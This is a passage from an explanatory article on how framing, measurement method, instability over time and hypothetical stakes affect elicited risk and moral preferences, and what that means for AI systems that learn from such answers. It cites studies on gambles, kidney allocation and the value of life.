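The second row is a problem for prospect theory, which gives an outcome of zero no value. Leaving that outcome out should therefore not matter, yet the effect vanished. Fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people choose by the gist of the options, explains the result better. With the full wording, the choice is between "some are saved" and "some are saved or none are". Without the mention of "none", both options mean "some are saved", so the gist no longer favours either.

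Lopsided descriptions explain only part of the framing effect, though for some time these results suggested that they explained all of it. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested all 18 ways of describing the good side, the bad side or both sides of each option. Most of the variation followed the balance of good and bad information, but some effect of gain or loss wording remained. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans. Among the 477 who chose between fully described options, the effect persisted at about half the usual size (measured in log-odds). Stating both the survivors and the deaths therefore improves a vignette with little effort, but it doesn't make the wording neutral.

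### Prices, stages and lists

Besides gain and loss wording, answers also depend on whether people are asked to choose between gambles or to price them. In 1971, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. Suppose someone chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 30% chance of $35, but values the first at $9 and the second at $12. Under the constant-r utility function, the choice implies an r above 0.12 (mild risk aversion), while the $12 price implies an r of about −0.12 (mild risk seeking). Tversky and Kahneman attribute the discrepancy to anchoring, in which a number people have in mind (here, presumably, the $35 prize) pulls their answer towards it. They cite several experiments in which paying people for their choices did not remove such inconsistencies.

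Describing a gamble in stages also changes people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman offered 81 people a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and 42% took the $30 option. Another 85 considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with nothing. Before it began, they chose whether reaching the second stage would give them $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. The overall odds are identical, but 74% chose the $30. People seem to ignore the first stage and treat the $30 as certain. An assistant's questions often have this form ("if your flight is late, would you rather...?"), and the answers may not match what the user would say about the trip as a whole. Similarly, people found a vaccine that halves the risk of a disease more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as working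 in half of all cases.

The format of the numbers matters less consistently. In the 2022 experiment, the gain and loss effect appeared whether people read chances as fractions, percentages or words. But McKenzie and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes to risk change when a vignette gives the percentage of lives saved instead of the number. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also seem more threatening than 0.1 in 100. Developers should therefore be careful about pooling answers to questions in different formats.

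Adding a clearly inferior third option can also change which of the other two people prefer. Placing the sure option first sometimes enlarges the framing effect, although the effect remained when DeKay randomised the order. The range of rows in a price list could similarly affect choices. Suppose someone has no firm view and switches halfway down. On Holt and Laury's ten rows, they make five safe choices, which implies an r between 0.15 and 0.41. If the experimenter drops the first two rows, they switch after the original row 6, which implies an r between 0.41 and 0.68.

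### Error, information or no settled preference?

Researchers disagree about what these inconsistencies reveal, and a designer should treat the data differently depending on who is right.

Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to perspective. The apparent heights of two mountains may change as a traveller moves, but their real heights stay the same. If preferences are like this, a designer can ask each question in several wordings, estimate how far each wording shifts the answers, and subtract the shift. Some of their results show clear errors. They asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73%. Combined, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the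 same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better pair. An AI could safely correct this mistake by adding up the consequences.

The disease problem offers no such check. Tversky and Kahneman concede that it isn't obvious which of the two preferences people should give up, so a designer who wants to remove the error doesn't know which answer to correct. It is also doubtful that people regard their answers as mistaken. Kahneman and Tversky later wrote that people wish to answer both versions consistently, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the pair published no data on this. In two experiments by Frisch (1993), 69% and 47% of those who showed the effect agreed that the two versions should be treated the same way. People's views hardly changed when McKenzie and colleagues gave them arguments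 for and against consistency in a version of the disease problem.

A second view is that people respond sensibly to information in the wording. Speakers tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and listeners pick this up. In one experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people rated a basketball player more highly when they read that the player "made 40% of shots" than "missed 60%", apparently because "made" led them to infer that typical players do worse. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to infer the average. If this view is right, removing the effect of the wording would discard part of what the person was responding to. A designer should instead store the wording with each answer, and tell people the relevant baseline so they don't have to guess it. However, McKenzie and colleagues accept that this explanation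 is not well established for risky choices. In the disease problem, both programmes have the same kind of wording, so it is unclear why people would infer from "saved" that the sure one is better.

The remaining possibility is that many people have no settled preference and form one partly in response to the question. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this can be rational. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without an exact price in mind, or may want both to guarantee some survivors and to keep the chance of saving everyone. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one option should settle the choice for a person who finds the two exactly equal, but not for a person who has no ranking.

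An experiment that Zhou and colleagues designed for another purpose shows how much wording can matter. The sure option always saved the health of 10 children, while the gamble saved 8, 10 or 12 on average. With the standard "saved" wording, 44%, 49% and 50% of people chose the gamble, and with the "damaged" wording, 70%, 63% and 70% did. Raising the gamble's average benefit from 8 to 12 children made no reliable difference, while the wording moved choices by 14 to 26 percentage points. This would be expected if most people had no precise ranking of the options. Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence that people simplify the numbers, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

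If a person's preferences are unsettled, a learner cannot recover a single number by collecting more answers, because no such number exists. The designer should record a range and let the person decide cases that fall within it. For example, a travel assistant might learn that its user would pay between $10 and $20 to avoid a tight connection. It could book the safer flight without asking if it costs $5 more, decline it if it costs $40 more, and ask if it costs $15 more.

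## Do the answers agree across methods and from day to day?

A person may answer the same question differently on different days, and may seem bold in one test of risk attitude and cautious in another. If either happens often, the answers an AI gets by asking once, in one way, will reflect the test or the day as well as the person.

### Reliability and validity

A kitchen scale is reliable if it gives the same reading each time it weighs the same bag of flour, and valid if that reading matches the flour's actual weight. A scale that always shows 600 grams for a 500-gram bag is reliable but not valid.

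Researchers usually measure a test's reliability by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Validity is harder to check, because nobody knows a person's true attitude to risk. Researchers instead ask whether people who score high on one test also score high on others meant to measure the same thing. They also ask whether the scores predict behaviour, which Mata, Frey and colleagues call predictive validity.

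An unreliable test cannot correlate strongly with any other test. Even if two tests measure exactly the same trait, their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.46 would be expected to correlate at only 0.46.

### One group of people, six paid tasks

*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared people's choices in six tasks, all played for money. It is the largest laboratory comparison, with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, each tested for a day in Basel or Berlin. The table shows, for each task, how many people took more risk than someone who cared only about the average payoff.

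| Task | What people do | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Pump up a balloon to earn points, and lose them if it bursts | 0% |
| Mixed price lists | Compare 56 gambles with one fixed gamble | 16% |
| Adaptive lotteries | Choose between pairs of gambles that change with earlier answers | 23% |
| Holt and Laury's price list | Make ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble | 24% |
| Marbles | Compare a grid of winning and losing marbles with an even gamble | 32% |
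| Cards | Turn over cards to collect gains, and stop before hitting a loss | 79% |

Only 13% of people fell on the same side of the line in all six tasks, about as many as chance would produce given the percentages in the table.

People who took more risk than others in one task, such as the card game, tended only weakly to do so in another, such as the balloon task. The rank correlations between pairs of tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11. The highest was between the two kinds of price list, which are nearly the same test.

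The results still disagreed when Pedroni and colleagues fitted a richer theory of choice, prospect theory, to three of the tasks. The typical person weighted losses 1.64 times as heavily as gains in the adaptive lotteries, but only 0.43 times as heavily in the card task. People's estimates from one task barely predicted their estimates from another. Differences in numeracy didn't explain the inconsistency, and correcting for measurement error changed the results little. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences while doing the task, and that each task leads them to do so differently.

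### Asking people to describe themselves

The same 1,507 people also filled in questionnaires. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) analysed 39 measures of three kinds. Nine came from tasks like those above. Another 22 were self-descriptions, such as how willing people are to take risks with their health or how much they seek thrills. The other eight recorded how often people did risky things, including smoking, drinking and gambling.

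Frey and colleagues call the self-descriptions "stated preferences", but people don't choose between options when they describe themselves. The lottery tasks are closer to risk vignettes, although the choices in those tasks had consequences.

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-descriptions with each other | 0.20 |
| Tasks with each other | 0.08 |
| Self-descriptions with tasks | 0.06 |
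| Self-descriptions with risky activities | 0.13 |
| Tasks with risky activities | 0.03 |

These correlations are all low, but the self-descriptions did better than the tasks throughout. At a correlation of 0.06, one score accounts for less than 0.5% of the differences between people on the other.

After six months, 109 people took the whole battery again. Their two scores correlated at 0.68 on average for self-descriptions, 0.65 for risky activities and 0.46 for tasks. With a correlation of 0.46, people who scored well above average the first time typically score less than half as far above it the second time.

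Unreliability therefore explains only part of the disagreement between tasks. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.46 should correlate at about 0.46 if they measure the same thing, but the average correlation was 0.08. The correlations rose when Frey and colleagues corrected them all for unreliability, but the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained.

Frey and colleagues also found a general factor, a single score that summarises what the measures have in common. It was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, but it accounted for only about 19% of the total variation in the measures they modelled and almost none of the variation in the tasks. People seem to have a stable tendency to take risks, but choices between lotteries measure it poorly.

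A much larger analysis has since reached a similar result. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk-taking from long-running surveys of 579,114 people. They estimated that 61% of the differences between people in self-descriptions were not random error, compared with 25% for tasks, which included hypothetical as well as paid choices. The tasks should have had an advantage, because most of them combined several choices while most of the self-descriptions were single questions.

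Reports of risky activities averaged 60%, but the figure was 91% for smoking and 18% for ethical matters such as cheating. Agreement between measures was again low, and Bagaïni and colleagues question whether the measures capture the same thing.

### What one general question can predict

Economists have often distrusted self-descriptions because people lose nothing by giving a false one. The main evidence in favour of self-descriptions comes from a German national survey that asked 22,019 people whether they were generally prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them, on a scale from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks").

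To test whether the answers predicted choices involving real money, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) asked another 450 people the same question in *Individual risk attitudes*. These people were chosen to represent the adult population. More than 20 minutes later, they made 20 choices between a sure amount and an even chance of €300, knowing that one in seven of them would be paid. People who had said they were willing to take risks required larger sure amounts to give up the gamble. This relationship remained after controlling for age, sex, income and many other characteristics.

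The German experiment's result is compatible with the near-zero correlations from Basel and Berlin. In a sample of 450, a correlation of only about 0.16 is enough to pass a strict test of statistical significance (p < 0.001). The experiment therefore shows that answers to the general question are related to paid choices, but the relationship may be weak.

The general question did better at predicting everyday conduct. It predicted whether people held shares, were self-employed, played sports and smoked. The survey also asked about willingness to take risks in driving, money, leisure, health and work. People's answers for different areas of life were strongly but not perfectly correlated, and the question about a given area was the best predictor of conduct there. The health question, for example, predicted smoking better than the general question did. In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmen,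 Falk and colleagues (2005) report that the general question predicted every behaviour they examined, while the standard lottery question did not predict every one.

The survey is limited as evidence because people reported their own smoking and investments, so anyone with a distorted picture of themselves could have distorted both answers in the same direction. The general question also includes no stakes or odds, so someone who answers 3 may dislike risk or may think the world is dangerous.

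For an AI, the greater difficulty is that the scale has no units. A user who answers 7 is probably bolder than one who answers 4, but neither number shows how much they would pay to avoid a tight connection. A price list does give a figure of that kind, a certainty equivalent or an r, which is easy to calculate with. But the figure depends heavily on which list the user saw, and it is less likely to stay the same over time than an answer to the general question. A developer might use the general question to sort users into broad groups, but could not get the agent's utility function from it.

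### Who should get the kidney?

Kidney allocation is much closer than gambles for small sums to the decisions that worry people who work on machine ethics, because researchers have tried to build the public's answers into the software that allocates organs.

A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when their own willing donor's kidney is unsuitable for them, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. Several sets of swaps may be equally good by the algorithm's usual standard, for instance if they allow the same number of transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) used judgments about patients to break such ties.

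The method starts with pairs of invented patients. People read a few facts about each patient and say which of them should get the only available kidney. The analyst then applies the Bradley–Terry model, with each patient's score equal to a weighted sum of their features:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ and B₁ might be the years of life each patient would gain, and β₁ is the weight a person gives to each year. The computer estimates the weights from the person's answers, much as it would estimate r from choices between gambles.

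Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.8 for each elderly dependent and 0.2 for each year on the waiting list. Patient A would gain 10 years, has one dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. The 10 extra years of life count 1.0 in favour of B, while the dependent and the two extra years of waiting count 1.2 in favour of A. A leads by 0.2, so the model predicts that this person will choose A about 55% of the time. An algorithm can use such weights to score any real patient and choose between tied sets of swaps.

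Developers usually collect such answers in a single session. This would be safe if people gave the same answers a week later, so researchers at Duke University and elsewhere asked people the same questions again to check.

### Asking ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) invited people to as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Three were meant to be easy and three to divide opinion. After removing people who had answered fewer than half the questions, the researchers had 19 participants in one study and 52 in another.

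Their main measure was response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their most common answer. Someone who picks Patient A in eight of ten sessions is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

People's answers were almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs, averaging between 99.0% and 99.6%, and less stable on the four pairs that divided opinion, averaging between 86% and 90%. According to the paper's summary, people changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time, but the results for the individual pairs imply 10–14%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

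Most answers did not change, but an instability of 14% means that answers from two sessions will differ more than 14% of the time. If a person randomly departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, any two of their answers to the same question will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. A developer who asks once has a 14% chance of recording the unusual answer and can't tell from that answer alone whether this has happened.

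Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with a larger group of 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. The patients now had eight features, including the percentage chance that the body would reject the kidney. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and higher when the features were evenly split.

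Both studies used American or online volunteers with nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. On the other hand, the participants who kept returning were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out. Other kinds of moral judgment seem about as changeable. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their verdict.

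### Does the person's rule change too?

An AI trained on these answers has to decide about patients nobody has compared, so it needs the person's general rule as well as their verdicts on six pairs. Model stability measures how consistent that rule is across sessions. The analyst trains a separate model on a person's answers from each of two sessions, then checks how often the two models choose the same patient in a large set of new pairs.

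Boerstler and colleagues compared the results with how often models of different people agreed, and with how often models of an invented chooser who always followed a fixed rule agreed. Models of the invented chooser also disagreed sometimes, because 60 answers are not enough to determine a rule.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
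| Invented chooser with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Two models of the same person, each based on a different session, agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of two different people. This small gap probably exaggerates how changeable people are, because the same-person models each drew on one session and so contained more error than the different-person models, which drew on all of each person's sessions. Even so, real people were clearly less consistent than the invented chooser, who was also judged on single sessions.

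Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance agreement. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. They then split people at the median on both answer stability and model stability. There were 147 people with stable answers and stable models, 153 with neither, and about 50 in each of the mixed groups.

The unstable people were harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors in every group.

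Better algorithms could remove only some of this error. If someone departs from their usual answer to a pair at random 20% of the time, no model can correctly predict their answer more than 80% of the time. Pooling many people's answers averages out such noise. That may be good enough for a public policy, but it doesn't help an assistant that is supposed to reflect one person's views. Similar inconsistency affects the ratings that developers use to train language models.

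### Noise or a change of mind?

Suppose a participant favours patients with children in the first week and patients who have waited longest in the second. An AI should follow the later answers if the participant has thought about fairness and now regards the earlier ones as mistaken, but not if the participant was tired when giving them.

Haste and misclicks explain little of the instability. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer, on average, over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The better explanation is that the decisions were close. People's answers tended to be less stable when the two patients' scores were closer under their own weights (the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.54 on the contested pairs).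 The number of features to compare mattered less, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed on all five.

Disagreement between sessions should grow with the time between them if people's views are changing, but not if their answers are only noisy. Keswani and colleagues found that it did grow, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12 between model stability and the time between sessions). Among the people who were unstable on both measures, models also became less accurate in three of the four comparisons as more questions separated the training answers from the test. So there was some real drift within two weeks, but more noise. The balance could be different over years.

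However, drift is not always a considered change of mind. People whose answers were stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or grown bored and looked for a shortcut. At the end, Keswani and colleagues asked those who completed all five sessions to rate how important each feature was. The stable groups, whose choices depended on very few features, still rated relatively many as important. That fits a shortcut slightly better than a settled conviction, though people often describe their own reasoning badly.

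The same doubt arises with gambles. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students make risky choices before and after 24 practice rounds with real dice. In three of the four tests, the students as a group did not become detectably more cautious or bolder after practice, although individual students changed their choices. With price lists, students who made mistakes recording the practice results were more likely to become cautious. Their second answers may reflect confusion about the task more than a discovery about what they wanted.

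The designer should respond differently to each explanation. If the answers vary because of noise, the designer has reason to ask several times and average them. If the person has changed their mind, that is a reason to give the latest answers more weight. If the person finds two patients equally deserving, the AI should record a tie. But a list of choices looks much the same in all three cases, so Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

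Developers cannot avoid the problem by asking only easy questions. Nearly everyone agrees on those, so developers would learn little about how a particular person trades years of life against years of waiting. The close cases determine the weights, but people also contradict themselves most often in those cases. Boerstler and colleagues add that even when the chooser has no preference between two patients, one gets the kidney and the other keeps waiting.

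## Do people choose the same way when nothing is at stake?

The answers in those studies did not affect who received a kidney, and answers to most risk vignettes also have no real consequences. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between such answers and the choices people make when the consequences are real.

Kahneman and Tversky defended hypothetical questions in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. They argued that experiments with real money usually involve small sums and many near-identical gambles, so the results may not generalise. A hypothetical question can involve any sum. They acknowledged that their method assumes "people often know how they would behave in actual situations of choice" and have no special reason to hide their preferences. Holt and Laury quoted this passage and tested the first assumption with much larger sums than most experimenters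 can afford.

### Raising the stakes

The top prize on Holt and Laury's usual ten-row price list was $3.85. They also multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times, the safer option paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9.

In the full version of the experiment, people completed the list four times: with small real prizes, large hypothetical prizes, large real prizes and small real prizes again. Before the round with large real prizes, they had to give up their first-round winnings so that earlier luck would not affect their caution. Nobody refused. The table shows the average number of safe choices out of ten. Some people in the first row skipped one of the two rounds with large prizes.

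| Large prizes | Small, real | Large, hypothetical | Large, real | Small, real, again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the small ones (175 people) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times (19 people) | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times (18 people) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Large prizes made people much more cautious when the money was real but hardly affected them when it was hypothetical. Of the 93 people who saw both versions at 20 times the original prizes, 44 made more safe choices when the money was real and seven made fewer. At 90 times the original prizes, six of the 18 people refused the riskier option until the last row, where it paid $346.50 for certain. In the row before, they gave up about $136 of average payoff to avoid a 10% chance of getting only $9.

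One extra safe choice can make a considerable difference to an AI that relies on the answers. Six safe choices imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68, and seven imply an r between 0.68 and 0.97. At the midpoints of these ranges, an even chance of $77 or $2 is worth about $25 to someone who makes six safe choices and about $17 to someone who makes seven.

Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the large real prizes in this design always came after other rounds, so people might have become more cautious through practice. In their own experiment with 178 students, all for real money, some saw prizes ten times the original size straight away and others saw the small prizes first. The average r was 0.37 for small prizes, 0.57 for large prizes seen first and 0.74 for large prizes seen second. Larger prizes therefore made people more cautious, but accounted for only a little over half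 of the apparent effect.

Harrison and colleagues did not test hypothetical prizes, so Holt and Laury ran a new experiment in which 168 students each completed the list once, under one condition. The average numbers of safe choices were:

| | Small prizes | Prizes 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Hypothetical | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The order of the rounds therefore can't explain the original result. People who imagined the large prizes chose almost exactly like those who imagined the small ones, while people who could win the large prizes were more cautious.

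### Studies that find no gap

Other researchers have found that payment makes little difference. Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, gave a five-row version of the list to 179 students in Spain, 360 parents in Nigeria and 360 parents in Honduras. They randomly assigned people to receive their winnings, to have a one in ten chance of receiving them, or to receive nothing.

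Paid and unpaid people made almost the same number of safe choices: 2.85 and 2.77 in Spain, 3.08 and 3.09 in Nigeria, and 2.00 and 2.14 in Honduras. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, so Brañas-Garza and colleagues also tested how large a difference their data could rule out. They could rule out a difference of three quarters of a safe choice in all three countries, and of half a safe choice in Spain and Nigeria but not in Honduras. The one-in-ten payment made the Spanish students take more risks than either of the other groups, which is hard to explain if real money simply makes people take the task more seriously.

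A larger online experiment used four standard tests of risk attitude with 821 private investors, 244 professional investors and 415 students. Some received only a fixed fee, while others could also win money depending on their choices. The chance to win money made no significant difference in ten of the 12 comparisons (four tests for each of three groups). The two exceptions were both on Holt and Laury's list, where students and professional investors were slightly more cautious when they could win money. When 213 of the students returned six months later and switched conditions, the chance to win money made no significant difference on any test.

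These results conflict with Holt and Laury's less than they seem to. In the 2005 experiment, payment made no difference for small prizes either, and most of the later prizes were small. The Nigerian parents won an average of $0.33, and the top prize in Spain was €10. The investors could win up to €46.20 on the Holt and Laury list, which is substantial for an experiment but far below $346.50. The studies suggest that people can predict their own choices about small gambles fairly well, but provide little evidence about whether they can do so when a large part of their income is at risk.

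### Equal averages, different effects

Fitzgerald argues that researchers have concluded too much from comparisons of paid and unpaid answers (*Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, 2024; published in *Experimental Economics*, 2026). Even if paid and unpaid people give the same answers on average, they may respond differently to a change in the question.

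Suppose an experimenter words a vignette in two ways. When the money is real, 50% of people choose the sure option under either wording. When it is hypothetical, 60% choose it under the first wording and 40% under the second. If half the people read each wording, the overall share is 50% in both conditions, so comparing the averages shows no hypothetical bias, even though the wording affects people's choices only when the money is hypothetical.

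Fitzgerald expresses the point with a standard regression:

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS

Here Y is the person's answer, D is 1 for the second wording and 0 for the first, and S is 1 if the choice is hypothetical and 0 if it is real. The effect of the wording is β₁ for real choices and β₁ + β₃ for hypothetical ones, so β₃ is the hypothetical bias in that effect. The average hypothetical answer minus the average real answer is instead β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who read the second wording. In the example, β₂ is 10 points and β₃ is −20, so this difference is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0.

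Fitzgerald tested whether this happens in practice by re-analysing an experiment in which people divided €5 between themselves and a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope, and they could give some away, or in the stranger's, and they could take some. People left the stranger 9.3 percentage points more of the money when the choice was hypothetical. But the effect of the "give" version on that share, compared with the "take" version, was about 9.5 points lower when the choice was hypothetical, which could not have been predicted from the first result alone.

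The second estimate is imprecise (standard error 5.2 points), and the data don't rule out an effect of zero. Fitzgerald's logical point still holds, but the re-analysis doesn't show how often the problem arises. The problem matters most to a developer who uses vignettes to learn how people respond to changes, such as a longer delay or a higher stake. The studies that found equal averages don't show that those responses would be the same with real consequences.

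### The Allais bets with five months' income at stake

The Allais pattern is also a difference between answers to two questions. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 955 students in Nairobi, using Allais's odds. The first question was again a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, and the second was a choice between two unlikely prizes. The large-prize version replaced Allais's $1 million and $5 million with 10,000 shillings (about $80) and 50,000 shillings, the latter about five months' income for the median participant. In the small-prize version, the prizes were a hundredth as large.

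Under expected utility theory, the same share of people should choose the safer option in both questions. The table shows the share who chose it in each.

| Prizes | First question | Second question | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| Small, hypothetical | 28% | 11% | 17 |
| Large, real | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Large, hypothetical | 48% | 17% | 31 |

People departed further from expected utility theory here when the real prizes grew, with the difference rising from 10 to 24 points. Allais had predicted this, though some economists have argued that people would follow the theory if enough money were at stake. An AI that models its user as following expected utility theory may therefore be least accurate about the user's largest decisions.

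Gneezy and colleagues also asked what researchers should do if they can't afford large prizes. In both questions, people's hypothetical choices about large prizes were closer to their real choices about large prizes than their real choices about small prizes were. People still understated their caution about large prizes, especially in the second question, where 17% chose the safer option hypothetically and 32% chose it for real money. With small prizes, people were more cautious in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

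However, the evidence for using large hypothetical prizes is mixed. For the difference between the two questions, Gneezy and colleagues could not show that large hypothetical prizes were a better guide than small real ones. In Holt and Laury's second experiment, people averaged 5.7 safe choices for both large hypothetical and small real prizes, so neither predicted the 6.7 they made for large real ones. It is unclear why hypothetical money made the Kenyan students more cautious but not the American ones. Perhaps a sure sum is easier to imagine losing than the better of two gambles.

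### Purchases, gifts and vaccines

Hypothetical bias is larger and more consistent when people say what they would pay for something. Fitzgerald cites a review of 35 willingness-to-pay studies, only two of which found no bias. The bias is especially severe for public goods such as environmental protection. Pooled estimates of the overstatement in such surveys range from 35% to 200%, so someone who would really pay $10 might say they would pay between $13.50 and $30.

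The same pattern appears with everyday goods. In another experiment that Fitzgerald re-analysed, people chose between two strawberry yogurts at various prices or bought neither. They were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when the choice was hypothetical than when they had to pay.

A likely reason is that saying yes to a purchase or a donation costs nothing in a survey but costs money in a shop. In a hypothetical choice between two gambles, both answers are equally free, and neither makes the person look more generous. (Moral choices with real victims raise further problems of this kind.)

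Suppose a travel assistant asks how much extra its user would pay for a ticket with a safer connection, and the user says $60. If the pooled estimates applied, the real figure would be between $20 and $44, so an assistant that took the answer at face value would spend too much on safety. But if it had learned the user's attitude from imaginary gambles for large sums, it would probably take too many risks. Answers to the two kinds of question can be biased in opposite directions, so no single correction for hypothetical bias would work for both. Some ways of asking about willingness to pay reduce the overstatement, but the designer has to know which error to expect.

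A 2024 vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues provides a real example of Fitzgerald's argument. People's stated willingness to be vaccinated correlated strongly with whether they got vaccinated, so a planner could have used the survey to identify who was likely to get a vaccine. But offering a donation as an incentive raised actual vaccination even though it lowered stated willingness, so a planner who tested the incentive by survey would have dropped a policy that worked.

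### What a dangerous job reveals

If stated answers are unreliable, researchers could observe real choices instead. This can be difficult, as it is for the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths.

Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in a given year in exchange for an extra $900. On average, one of them will die because of the risk, and together they receive $9 million. The value of a statistical life is then $9 million. This figure adds up what many people accept for small risks, and is not what anyone would accept for certain death. Luttmer (2024) notes in *Living Large or Long?* that estimates of the value of living longer typically come from such compensation for very small risks. A survey can produce the same kind of figure by asking people how much they would pay to reduce a risk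 by 1 in 10,000.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that revealed preferences, such as the workers' real choices, are not automatically better evidence. People who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than others. If the average person would demand $2,000 for the risk in the example, the figure for the whole population would be $20 million. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways, so some of the extra $900 may be for night shifts or dirty work.

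The calculation also assumes that workers know the risk. If they believe it is 2 in 10,000, the same $900 implies a value of only $4.5 million. Experience is unlikely to correct them, because a workplace with 100 such workers has a 90% chance of going ten years without a death from this cause. People taking a survey are at least told the risk, although they too may find 1 in 10,000 hard to think about.

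Even people who understand a risk may not act on their values. Abdel Haq and colleagues mention people who believe that life is priceless but don't fasten their seat belts. An AI that inferred their values from this behaviour alone would conclude that they care very little about dying. Choices also reveal preferences only among the available options. Someone who accepts a dangerous job because it is the only one in town hasn't shown how much they would give up for safety if they had two offers.

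The same problems affect the records that an AI assistant could learn from. A user's bookings reflect what the airline offered, what the user could afford and whether they were in a hurry. Clicking a link or pressing an approval button is a real choice too, but the consequences are usually so small that it is closer to answering a survey.

### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues used vignettes that avoid small probabilities. They showed Americans pairs of invented life stories, each several paragraphs long, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories described the person's work, family, friends and death. The researchers randomly varied features such as income and age at death (60 to 90), and worked out from the choices how much income people would trade for a longer life.

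The main analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. On average, people preferred longer lives, higher incomes and less hardship at work. Individual answers were less dependable. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they chose the same story 74% of the time. Two different people agreed on a given pair 61% of the time.

With this method, respondents don't need to understand tiny risks, and the results don't depend on who happens to take dangerous jobs. But nobody can choose a whole life in reality, so researchers can't directly test whether the answers match what people would do. The questions also leave out risk, and someone who prefers a life that ends at 85 to a richer one that ends at 75 may still take risks with their health every weekend.

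The researchers gave the same pairs to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its choices predicted a person's answer better than another person's answer did (a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.22), partly because the model was more consistent. But the people's answers were hypothetical, so a model that had learned people's hypothetical bias would have predicted them just as well. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether such models recover people's preferences or reproduce systematic biases.

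### Where unpaid answers are good enough

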